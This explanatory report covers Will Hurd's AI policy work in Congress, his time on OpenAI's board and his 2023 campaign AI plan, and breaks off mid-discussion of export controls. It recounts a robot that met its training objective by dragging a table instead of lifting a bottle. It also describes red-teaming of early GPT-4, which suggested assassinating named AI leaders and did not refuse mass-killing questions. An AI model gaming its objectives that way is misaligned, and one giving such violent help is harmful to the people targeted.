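# Will Hurd on the OpenAI board, 2021–2023, and his AI policy positions

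## Background: Hurd's work on AI in Congress and how OpenAI was governed

Will Hurd (born 1977) is an American politician and former CIA officer who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from May 2021 to June 2023. He grew up in San Antonio, Texas, studied computer science at Texas A&M University and spent about nine years in the CIA, part of that time undercover in Pakistan. He left the agency in 2009 to run for Congress, lost a Republican runoff the next spring and then worked as a consultant, mostly on cybersecurity. In 2014 he won Texas's 23rd district, which stretches along the Mexican border from San Antonio towards El Paso, and he held it from January 2015 to January 2021. He became chair of the House subcommittee on information technology in his first term, which is unusual.

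Hurd's AI work in Congress began in that subcommittee, and he did most of it with its senior Democrat, Robin Kelly of Illinois. They held three hearings and published a white paper in 2018, and in December 2020 they got the House to pass a resolution on national AI strategy. These documents are the best evidence of what Hurd thought about AI before he joined OpenAI. Two of his later claims about them need correcting.

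### The 2018 hearings

Hurd opened the first hearing on 14 February 2018. According to the transcript, the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's *Game Changers* (2018), his goal for the series was to learn what the United States had to do to stay ahead in AI. The witnesses came from the chipmakers Intel and NVIDIA, Georgia Tech, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. They wanted more federal research money. Ian Buck of NVIDIA said US funding had stayed roughly flat while other governments raised theirs.

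They agreed less about rules. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech wanted every algorithm to be able to explain its decisions. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, thought it would be a mistake to require this by law. He asked the members to choose, for their own sick child, between a medical system that explains its decisions and is right 80 percent of the time and an opaque one that is right 99 percent of the time. Etzioni also urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as self-driving cars and talking toys, rather than the field as a whole. Hurd's later proposal to require a government permit for powerful models departs from that advice because it would regulate the models themselves.

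Nobody on the panel expected human-level AI soon. Intel's witness guessed it would take 20 years or more before a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni thought machines might fool people earlier, but he put true human-level intelligence at least 20 to 25 years away. Buck compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

At the second hearing, on 7 March, officials described how federal agencies were using AI. Hurd wanted the technology to make dealings with the government quicker, cheaper and more secure, and he admitted he had expected to find little of it in use. Kelly criticized the Trump administration's budget and showed charts of China's growing investment. She says in the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's second *Game Changers* transcript (2018) that the budget would cut research spending outside the Defense Department by 21.2 percent.

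Jack Clark, then OpenAI's director of strategy and communications, testified for the company at the third hearing on 18 April, three years before Hurd joined its board. Clark told the members that existing regulatory tools were inadequate because the technology moved too fast, according to the House Subcommittee on Information Technology's third *Game Changers* transcript (2018). He wanted researchers to share norms and the government to measure AI progress so that it would have early warning of dangerous capabilities. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked about export controls, Clark said they did not really fit because AI ran on consumer hardware and relied on mathematics that teenagers learn worldwide.

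Clark also gave Hurd an example of what AI researchers call alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. OpenAI had trained a robot to reach for a water bottle, expecting it to pick the bottle up, but the robot learned to drag the whole table towards itself. This met the objective as written without doing what its designers intended. Clark told the story in reply to Hurd's question about algorithms that predict whether a person will commit a crime, where a similar error would be harder to notice and would affect someone's life.

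Hurd ended by asking each witness what Congress should do next. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, said legislation might be difficult and suggested a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion that sets a national goal. Hurd eventually settled for something similar.

### The white paper

That September, Hurd and Kelly (2018) summarized the hearings in *Rise of the Machines*. They distinguished narrow AI, which does one task, from general AI, which can move between tasks by reasoning, and took all their examples from narrow AI. General AI is close to what OpenAI calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can learn and apply intelligence across a wide range of problems, as people do. Hurd's main written work on AI as a legislator therefore left aside the technology that OpenAI aims to build.

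Hurd and Kelly's first recommendation was a "steady increase" in federal research funding. They gave no figure and argued for it largely by pointing to China, where research spending had risen 200 percent between 2000 and 2015. They feared that an authoritarian government with a lead in AI would gain an edge in cyberattacks and would have fewer scruples about autonomous weapons.

Estimates of how many jobs automation threatened varied widely. One Oxford study estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at risk, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found a high risk for about 14 percent of jobs in its member states. Hurd and Kelly did not choose between the two estimates. They recommended more education and retraining, which would make sense under either, and asked the federal government to start with its own workforce.

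They were more specific about bias. They cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that software some judges used in bail and sentencing decisions was inaccurate and biased against Black defendants. They concluded that any agency using AI for consequential decisions about people should make sure the algorithms are accountable and open to inspection. They were better at describing malicious uses of AI than at proposing responses. They covered AI-assisted hacking, faked videos and stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, then asked the government to prepare.

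They modeled their approach to regulation on the internet policy of the 1990s, when Washington mostly held back from regulating. They wanted agencies to first ask whether existing law already covered a risk, and to add rules only where it did not. Before any new regulation, they wanted a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety of AI products, and they thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, should have a leading role in writing it. Hurd later wanted NIST to issue permits for powerful models, but in 2018 he was asking it only for a way to measure safety.

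### The push for a national strategy

Hurd spent his last two years in Congress trying to turn this into a national strategy. He announced the plan in March 2019, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. Congressional Rep. plans national strategy to maintain global artificial intelligence lead*. That September, having decided not to run again, he said it was among his goals for his remaining 14 months, according to FedScoop's *Will Hurd wants a national AI strategy before he leaves office* (2019). In October, he and Kelly partnered with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

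The partnership produced four papers in 2020, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics. Two made firmer demands than the 2018 white paper. The security paper called for strict export controls to keep sensitive technology from China, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Report Calls for Prioritizing National Security in AI Development*. The research paper called for roughly doubling federal spending on AI research, according to i360Gov's *Report recommends doubling federal funding for AI research*. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acknowledgements for AI Whitepapers* thanks nine companies for financial support for the series, including Amazon and Palantir, which both sell technology to the federal government.

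In September 2020 Hurd and Kelly introduced the result as a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must adopt. By the end of that month Hurd was "twisting arms" for more cosponsors, according to *National AI strategy resolution could pass during lame duck session* (Office of Rep. Robin Kelly, 2020). On 4 December they introduced a new version, H.Res. 1250, as a simple House resolution, which did not need the Senate's approval. The House adopted it four days later.

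The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives* (2020), keeps most of the white paper's positions and adds detail:

- Research: the government should increase its investment in AI, and Congress should consider a shared national computing and data resource for researchers. The think-tank paper's call for a doubling is gone, and no other figure replaces it.
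- Workforce: more money for science and computing education, on-the-job training, and federal hiring that does not shut out skilled people who lack a degree.
- Bias: federal support for research on fairness and privacy, and policies to identify the data behind the algorithms that agencies use.
- Security: better methods for testing AI, with priority for non-critical tasks until systems are reliable enough for more.
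- China and Russia: export and investment controls, including on semiconductors and the machines that make them, alongside talks with both governments about AI safety and crisis communications.

The last item departs furthest from the 2018 work. Clark had told the subcommittee that export controls did not suit software and mathematics. The 2020 text includes hardware in such controls, which partly answers his objection because advanced chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. The text also proposes talks, but Hurd does not mention talking to Beijing in his speech for the resolution (Congressional Record, 2020), where he warns that "Mandarin and the yuan" could come to dominate the global economy.

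The position on regulation had changed little. Oversight would still start with a review of existing rules, with closer attention to riskier uses, and the resolution contains nothing like a license or permit for AI models.

### Two claims about this record

Hurd has said that he held the first AI hearing in Congress. His website biography, *Dedicated to a better America*, calls the February 2018 session the "first-ever hearing" on the subject, and Kelly told the House much the same in December 2020. Axios repeated the claim in *First AI plan in Republican primary*, while covering his presidential campaign in 2023, then issued a correction saying that Hurd chaired the first AI hearing in the House and that the Senate had held one in 2016. The conclusion of Hurd and Kelly's white paper lists the six AI hearings held before the paper, including Senate hearings in 2016 and 2017. The corrected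 claim is consistent with that list.

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat who founded the Congressional AI Caucus, wanted a national framework before Hurd did. He introduced a bill for one in December 2017, two months before Hurd's first hearing. In Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, he complained that the United States lacked the kind of strategy that Japan, China and Canada already had.

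The second claim is less accurate. On the same website, Hurd gives the national AI strategy as an example of legislation he "got signed into law" and describes its "enactment", but no president signed it. It was a simple resolution, which states the opinion of one chamber, does not go to the Senate or the president, and cannot compel an agency to act or spend money. MeriTalk's *National AI Strategy Bill Clears the House* called the measure non-binding when it passed, and LegiScan's legislative tracking page, *US HR1250* (2020), shows no action after 8 December. The original version was a concurrent resolution, which would not have gone to the president either.

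"Strategy" also overstates what the House endorsed, which was a set of principles that should guide one. The resolution lists earlier federal efforts, including research plans from 2016 and 2019 and a Trump executive order on AI leadership. While the work was under way, Hurd described a more modest aim, telling Axios for *U.S. should boost AI spending to compete with China, paper argues* that the point was to leave "a structure in place that future Congresses can use". That describes the resolution fairly, and getting it through a divided House in the last weeks of a session was a real but limited achievement.

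### OpenAI's structure in 2021

In May 2021, Hurd joined the board of OpenAI, a charity that controlled a company. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others had founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. That mission was legally binding. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, likens it to a contract with California and Delaware, in which the charity receives privileges such as tax exemption and the states' attorneys general can hold it to its purpose in return.

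By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the most advanced AI models. They set up a capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could raise money from investors and pay them up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. For example, if the cap were ten times the investment, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $100 million. Anything above the caps was to go to the charity.

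The cap limited what investors could earn. OpenAI also told investors and employees, in the subsidiary's operating agreement, that the subsidiary's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The charity kept ultimate control of the subsidiary, so the charity's directors, the nonprofit board, had the final say. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can expect them to protect the value of the shares. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, and could in principle turn down a profitable product or deal that they thought would harm it.

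The directors could also dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Altman in November 2023, five months after Hurd left, but he returned within days. The structure gave the directors clear legal authority over a business that depended on outside money to pursue its mission, and it lasted in this form until OpenAI restructured in 2025.

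## On the OpenAI board, May 2021 to June 2023

Hurd joined the nonprofit board on 3 May 2021, four months after he left Congress. OpenAI (2021) said it chose him because its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said Hurd had a rare combination of the two. Greg Brockman, then chairman and chief technology officer, said that "AI public policy expert" was not a common title and that Hurd was one of the leading experts. The company was a little generous in crediting him with legislation "outlining a national strategy" for AI, since this was the non-binding House resolution of 2020.

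Hurd served on the board alongside his job as a managing director at Allen & Company, a New York investment bank that specializes in media and technology deals. He was also a trustee of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank on transatlantic relations.

Hurd became the board's ninth member. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, by Loeber, reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Altman, Brockman and the research scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other outsiders were Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky, founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy; Shivon Zilis, who worked for Elon Musk's companies; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

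Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined on 8 September 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Karnofsky left that autumn because his wife was helping to start a competitor, Anthropic. The board then had nine members until early 2023. Hurd was one of two directors with a background in policy for most of his time on the board.

### Hurd's own account

OpenAI has not published minutes of these meetings. The main first-hand source on Hurd's experience is his January 2024 Politico Magazine essay, *I Was on the Board of OpenAI*. He recalls being "freaked out" by a briefing on the model that became GPT-4, a reaction he had had only once before in more than two decades of national security work. He saw the model as the first step towards AGI, and thought AGI's consequences could be as irreversible as those of nuclear war.

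The briefing probably took place in 2022. Hurd does not give a date, but he saw the model before it was named GPT-4. OpenAI was giving selected customers access to it by August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Hurd does not describe what he saw the model do.

Nathan Labenz had a similar reaction. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he describes getting access that August because his company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer. Within hours he was calling it a "paradigm shifting technology", and he soon preferred it to web search.

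Hurd also writes that a "supermajority" of the board's conversations during his time concerned safety and alignment. He attributes this to what the directors were seeing. In his strongest claim about the technology, he says that at every meeting OpenAI's engineers could demonstrate "with mathematical certainty the potential future advances" of AI.

### Scaling laws and "mathematical certainty"

Hurd does not name the engineers' method, but it was probably scaling laws, judging by how OpenAI was planning its models at the time. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power for training, so they can train some small models, fit a curve to the results and estimate the loss of a much larger model before building it.

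OpenAI's researchers give the formula they used in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power used in training and L is the loss. The researchers get a, b and c by fitting the curve to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows. However large C gets, the loss can't fall below c, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 1.5 and a small model has a loss of 3.0, which leaves 1.5 that more training could reduce. If b is −0.05, 10,000 times more computing power shrinks that part to about 63 percent, or 0.95. Adding the floor back gives a predicted loss of 2.45 for the large model.

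For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used up to 10,000 times less computing power. The researchers made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal code that they had kept out of the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. A director who saw charts like this at meeting after meeting could easily conclude that progress could be calculated in advance.

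Such predictions were still not mathematically certain, because a scaling law is a pattern that researchers have observed and extended, and no proof guarantees that the next model will follow it. A larger problem is that loss is an average over a great deal of text, not a direct measure of ability. A model can lower its loss by getting slightly better at common phrases, and the loss alone does not show whether the model can now plan a cyberattack. OpenAI wrote only that it could predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

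Later research supports this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models improve from the start on some tasks, but on others do no better than random guessing until their loss drops below a threshold. Someone who knows the next model's loss but not the threshold cannot tell whether such an ability will appear. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

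The 2024 research also found that loss predicts performance on many tasks regardless of model size, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that this link holds well as long as the training data stay the same. OpenAI therefore had good grounds for telling its directors that the next model would be better, but much less basis for telling them what new abilities it would have, which is what a board worried about safety most needs to know.

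OpenAI's staff seem to have had this difficulty with GPT-4 even after training it. In a 2022 customer interview, they asked Labenz whether it could be useful for professional work. He said he already preferred it to seeing a human doctor, but they told him they were not sure it would succeed where earlier models had not. Labenz also quotes Altman telling the Financial Times in 2023 that he could not say exactly what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 did not.

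### What the directors knew

Hurd describes the board as absorbed in safety and impressed by its briefings. Other directors from the same period say Altman withheld important information from them.

The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, when Hurd had been a director for a year and a half. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner told The TED AI Show in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said Altman had withheld information for years and in some cases lied outright. According to Toner, he gave the directors inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked, and he did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

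*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported on 29 May that OpenAI had not answered Fortune's request for comment. The next day, two members of the new board, chairman Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, responded in The Economist to an article there by Toner and McCauley and rejected their claims about events at the company.

Taylor and Summers relied mainly on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over product safety or the pace of development. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) led with this finding. Taylor and Summers added that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" with them during six months of almost daily contact. They described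 ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

Their point about ChatGPT is fair, since few people expected a research release to matter so much. But it is an argument that the omission was minor, and it does not contradict Toner's account of learning about the launch on Twitter. The rest of the reply is mostly irrelevant here, because WilmerHale's finding concerns why the directors fired Altman, not how well he had informed them a year earlier, and his openness with a new board is weak evidence of how he treated the old one.

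More testimony came in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in Oakland, California. Zilis testified on 6 May that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, report that she attributed the concern to the "entire board" and said the directors discussed it at a meeting. McCauley said Altman had failed to inform the board of the decision to launch, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), a secondhand digest.

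The jury watched Toner's recorded deposition the same day. In it, she repeated that the directors had learned of ChatGPT through social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Local News Matters calls the product "ChatGPT-4" in its account of this testimony, probably by mistake. That name would suggest that the board did not know about GPT-4 either, but Toner's 2024 interview and the Daily Journal both refer to ChatGPT, and Hurd had a briefing on GPT-4 before its release.

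These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman. Zilis works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's lawyers called Zilis and played Toner's deposition because the testimony helped their case. Even so, the three directors gave consistent accounts about ChatGPT, which Taylor and Summers did not deny when they had the chance.

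### Safety reviews of GPT-4

The evidence about GPT-4 is more relevant to Hurd's claim because it concerns safety information. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review risky models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes a book excerpt by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insider accounts. According to that summary, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved one.

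Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Altman did not tell the board. Two trial witnesses gave similar accounts. Toner testified that she learned Microsoft had released a version without approval, according to Local News Matters. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed the model in India through its Bing search engine before the committee evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks.

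Toner also said in her deposition that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, but she granted that the committee's procedures became "less slapdash" over time. In her deposition, which the jury saw on 7 May, McCauley said that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). It is unclear from the coverage how much of this happened before Hurd left, but some of Toner's complaints, including one about a release that skipped safety review in November 2023, clearly came later.

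Labenz, who was not on the board, volunteered for OpenAI's "red team" after first trying GPT-4. OpenAI had asked this group of about 30 people to look for dangerous behavior before the model's release, and he worked on it for two months. The early version tried to fulfil almost any request, and when he played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A later version was supposed to refuse such requests, but it still did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He still supported GPT-4's release, but he warned OpenAI that its successor might be too dangerous without better controls.

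In autumn 2022 Labenz told a member of the nonprofit board about his worries. The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but had not used it. When the director followed up, OpenAI's staff said Labenz couldn't be trusted, and the company removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders. Labenz does not name the director but refers to "her", which rules out Hurd.

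### Safety on the agenda

Hurd's claim about what the directors discussed is compatible with his former colleagues' complaints that they lacked the facts, because a board can spend most of its time on safety and still be poorly informed about it. If the directors spent an hour on GPT-4's risks believing that the safety committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one, that hour would count towards the supermajority of time Hurd described, but they could still have reached the wrong conclusion. The directors depended heavily on Altman, whom Toner called their "main conduit" to the company.

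The demonstrations would not have fixed this, because they show a model's strengths on examples the presenter picks, but Labenz needed weeks of testing to find out how badly the early GPT-4 behaved. A frightening demonstration might make directors talk more about safety without showing them whether the company's controls worked. Hurd does not say whether he ever used the model himself or saw the results of safety tests.

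The directors did know about some matters. Zilis testified about a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She disliked the deal, but the two men's interests were disclosed to the board and neither man voted on it. In their reported testimony, Zilis, Toner and McCauley also did not dispute that safety dominated the board's meetings. Hurd's "supermajority" is plausible as a rough recollection, though no outsider can check it without minutes.

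Hurd's view of Altman's candor is unknown. If Zilis was right that the entire board objected to the handling of ChatGPT's launch, Hurd objected too, but his essay mentions neither the launch nor any trouble getting information. The press coverage of testimony by Zilis, Toner and McCauley does not mention him, so it does not show how he voted on the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion, which Zilis said she voted to approve. The full transcripts and exhibits may contain more, since reporters leave out most of what witnesses say. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but this does not show what Hurd thought, because the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable mission.

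Confidentiality may explain some of the silence. Helen Toner said in an interview with *The Cognitive Revolution* that former directors have continuing obligations not to reveal what the board discussed. Hurd presumably has the same obligations.

### Leaving the board

Hurd writes in the Politico essay that he stepped down on 1 June 2023 to seek the Republican nomination for president. He announced his candidacy on 22 June, according to Weissert's *Former CIA officer Will Hurd launches Republican presidential campaign* (2023). The press did not report the departure until 13 July, when Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023). Loeber dates the resignation itself to 13 July, but this seems to be the date of the news. Hurd's own date is better, and it fits the order of events, since he would have had good reason to leave before he started campaigning.

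One reason is that US tax law forbids charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit to take part in election campaigns. The ban covers the organization, and directors can still run for office in a private capacity, so a reader who cited the law in a comment on Loeber's timeline went a little too far in concluding that it forced Hurd out. Still, a sitting director running for president would have been an obvious risk for OpenAI.

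Hurd was the third director to leave that year. Hoffman had announced in March that he was leaving because of conflicts with his investments, and Zilis left the same month. OpenAI had not filled any of the three seats by November, when the six remaining directors split over whether Altman should stay.

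## From "American Reboot" to the campaign's AI plan, 2022–2023

Hurd's first book, *American Reboot*, came out on 29 March 2022, almost eleven months after he joined the OpenAI board. It is part memoir and part advice to the Republican Party. He began it in June 2019 and sent the last draft to the printers in August 2021, according to his blog post, also titled *American Reboot* (2022). He had been on the board for only three months by then, so the book is better evidence of what he thought when he left Congress than of what he learned at OpenAI.

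Hurd did not want to write a policy book and hoped *American Reboot* would read more like a novel, but the Kirkus reviewer found that AI took up "a big chunk" of it. According to Publishers Weekly, Hurd criticizes red tape that prevents innovation and wants government and business to work together to win a "New Cold War" with China. The opening chapter, which Simon & Schuster has put online, describes this as a contest over "global leadership of advanced technology" but does not mention AI or OpenAI. The author's note on the publisher's audiobook page lists him as an OpenAI board member. The Kirkus review mentions no proposal for regulating AI and says Hurd held the free market "sacrosanct", but eighteen months later he wanted the government to require permits for AI.

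While he was a director, Hurd (2021) argued in *The New Cold War with the Chinese Government* that Beijing wanted to replace the United States as the only superpower by 2049, and that the contest between them would decide whether AI benefited humanity or controlled it. He also wanted peaceful relations and profitable trade with China, and stressed that he opposed its government, not its people. The essay repeats his 2020 warning to the House about Mandarin and the yuan, so he held this view before he joined OpenAI's board.

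He explained the urgency on an undated Intel podcast, recorded while he worked at Allen & Company. He said races are usually healthy, but in AI "coming in second place can't happen" because the first mover gains so much. He thought AGI was closer than most people expected, and worried about a program that could study and persuade two billion people individually at the same time.

On the same podcast he compared AI to nuclear fission, which produces electricity when controlled and a bomb when not. He repeated the comparison at a New Hampshire town hall during his campaign. The comparison suggests much heavier regulation than the internet policy of the 1990s, which he and Robin Kelly had used as their model in 2018. But on the podcast he asked only that AI follow existing law and that developers deal with ethics and civil liberties while they build, since the Chinese government would not wait.

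### The January 2023 essay and the Dartmouth talk

Hurd was still a director when he published *What Does AI Stand For?*, a beginner's guide to AI, on 24 January 2023 (Hurd, 2023). It explains machine learning with pictures of cats, then defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, nearly word for word the definition in OpenAI's charter. He expected AGI to "wipe out a significant number of jobs" and concentrate wealth in the hands of a few AI tycoons, though he thought it would create new kinds of work and make life easier in the long run.

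He ended with four proposals:

- Voters should elect officials who understand technology.
- Congress should make people the legal owners of the data they produce.
- Congress should confirm that AI tools have to follow the law, without the special exemptions that social media companies received.
- Schools should teach coding and data science as early as possible.

None of these deals with the danger of a very powerful model, which is odd because Hurd had probably already had the GPT-4 briefing that he later said "freaked" him out. In the essay, he tells readers that the AI in films such as *Ex Machina* is "well beyond any realities of what we can currently achieve". Confidentiality would have kept him from describing GPT-4, but he could still have asked for stricter rules.

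Hurd updated the essay in January 2024. Some of it must be new, because it mentions an image generator that OpenAI released after the first version, so it is hard to be sure what he wrote in 2023. The updated list of proposals still did not include a permit, though he had campaigned for one by then.

By July 2023 Hurd had left the board and was running for president. He spoke for an hour at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, mostly about AI, according to Valley News. "We should be afraid of this," he said, then added that AI was going to be a tool and compared it to the internet. He told the audience that the country needed officials who understood "that regulation is needed in this case". The newspaper does not report which regulation he meant.

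His listeners were polite but not enthralled. Patty Anderson, a labor economist at Dartmouth, found him sensible but more focused on technology than she had expected. She was not very worried about jobs, since the makers of buggy whips had found other work when cars arrived. A student who planned to vote in the primary wanted to hear about taxes. When a reporter asked whether voters shared his concern, Hurd said his job was to talk about what was important, not what got people worked up on social media.

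### The campaign plan: regulation

Hurd's campaign published its AI plan, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, on 20 September 2023. The plan contains eleven proposals, each a sentence or two long, under three headings. Hurd introduces them by claiming that he held the first AI hearing in Congress and wrote the first national AI strategy, though neither claim is quite right. He also cites his time on the board of "the creator of ChatGPT".

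His first proposal on regulation, taken from the January essay, is to apply existing laws to AI tools and give developers no special exemption from liability. It would have little immediate effect, because AI developers had no general exemption to lose, but it would commit a Hurd administration to opposing one. Liability is harder to assign when, for example, a bank uses another company's model to screen loan applicants and the model discriminates. A court then has to divide the blame between the two firms. On the Intel podcast, Hurd had blamed users who set up a tool badly. The plan mentions only developers and offers no rule for dividing the blame.

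The second proposal is that creators should be "appropriately compensated when their creations are utilized in AI-generated content". Hurd would also extend the protection of people's names, images and likenesses to prevent abuse by deepfakes. Authors were then suing OpenAI over its use of their books, so the call for compensation was notable from a recent director. But its wording is ambiguous. The Washington Examiner's *Hurd leaps ahead in 2024 election with proposed plan for ‘harnessing’ AI* took it to mean payment whenever someone's work is used to train AI. Read literally, it covers only work that appears in a model's output. The difference is large, because a model may learn from millions of books and rarely reproduce a recognizable passage from any of them. Hurd does not explain who would set the price or how a writer would find out whether a model had used her work.

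The third item, the safety permit, is the only one that would create a new kind of government power over AI companies. Hurd justifies it only by comparing it to construction, where nuclear plants and parking lots both require permits. Those permits have little in common, since a parking lot needs approval from a local office and a nuclear plant has to satisfy a specialist federal regulator over several years. Hurd doesn't say which agency would issue the AI permit, what threshold would make an AI "powerful", what the penalty would be for not having a permit, or whether a developer would need one before training a model or only before releasing it.

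News reports differed on what the proposal would cover. Axios described it as licensing for "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Nextgov's *GOP presidential hopeful Hurd campaigns on AI policy* described it as a permit for large language models to operate "in select fields", which would be a much narrower rule. Hurd's text mentions neither language models nor particular fields. The Washington Examiner noted that Altman had also called for licensing.

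The campaign's plan omits one of Hurd's January proposals, which was for Congress to give people ownership of their data. Instead, it makes only a general promise to "safeguard privacy".

### Workforce and the 85 million jobs

The workforce section is the weakest. Hurd wants coding and data analytics to be standard subjects from middle school onwards, but states and school districts decide what American schools teach, and the federal government cannot legally dictate the curriculum. A president could offer money for courses and teachers, but the plan does not propose this. Hurd also notes at the top of the same page that AI is already "correcting code", but does not address what this means for children learning to program.

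He wants government to use AI to become more efficient and responsive, as he did in Congress, but doesn't say which service he would start with. In 2018 he and Kelly had also asked agencies to keep the algorithms behind important decisions open to inspection. The plan omits this condition. Its last item recommends AI as an "always-available tutor" for schoolchildren and for adults who want to change careers. People could use AI this way without any action by the president. The 2020 House resolution had at least called for on-the-job training.

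These measures are small compared with the threat described near the top of the page, "AI threatens 85 million jobs worldwide". Hurd gives no source for the number, but in 2020 the World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for labour market evolution in 2020-2025* estimated that 85 million jobs might be displaced by 2025. Hurd leaves out the forecast's other estimate, that 97 million new jobs might emerge, for a net gain of 12 million.

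The number is a poor fit in other ways. The Forum forecast the effects of a changing division of labor between people and machines of all kinds, and it covered 15 industries in 26 economies, not the whole world. It made the forecast two years before ChatGPT, and by September 2023 most of the forecast period had passed.

The 97 million figure is also somewhat questionable. The Forum extrapolated both numbers from a survey of employers, who expected declining roles to shrink by 6.4 percentage points as a share of their workforce and emerging roles to grow by 5.7 points. The expected losses in the surveyed companies were therefore slightly larger than the gains, and the surplus of new jobs depends on how the Forum scaled up the answers. Hurd could fairly have argued that the new jobs were uncertain or would go to different people. He had written in January that AI would create new kinds of jobs,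 so he knew that argument.

### National security

Hurd devotes five of his eleven proposals to national security, which fits his background and his view of AI as a contest with China.

Hurd would invest in research and "quickly deploy" advanced AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. This is less careful than the 2020 resolution, which would have started with non-critical tasks. He mentions in his introduction that AI is "determining where bombs are dropped", but proposes no rule about how much of that decision a person should make. At the border, he wants AI to help monitor "every mile", using the best available technologies and some "that don't yet exist". He doesn't give a cost or propose a limit on what the government could collect about the people who live there, many of them in his old district, which had 820 miles of border.

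He would share more information with allies, though he does not name any or propose an agreement for them to sign. He leaves out the resolution's talks with Beijing and Moscow on AI safety. He also wants "robust metrics" for judging foreign AI, which would help the government see how far the United States was ahead of or behind China. The safety permit would need the same kind of measurement, because an agency cannot decide whether an American model is safe without a way to test it. In 2018, Hurd and Kelly had asked for a safety standard for AI products, but in the plan Hurd asks only for a way to assess other countries' technology.

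The final proposal is for "strict regulations of sensitive AI technology exports". The Biden administration had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Hurd does not say whether he would go further or extend the controls to software and models.

### Export controls in 2016 and 2023

Seven years earlier, Hurd had criticized export controls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. In 2013 the members extended the controls to tools for covertly breaking into computers, to stop companies from selling them to repressive governments. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the change in May 2015 and received 264 public comments, most hostile, according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

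The proposed rule was a problem because defenders use the same knowledge as attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program may have to show a colleague abroad how an attack on it would work. Because the rule covered technology for developing intrusion software, the researcher might have needed a government license first, while criminals would have carried on without one.

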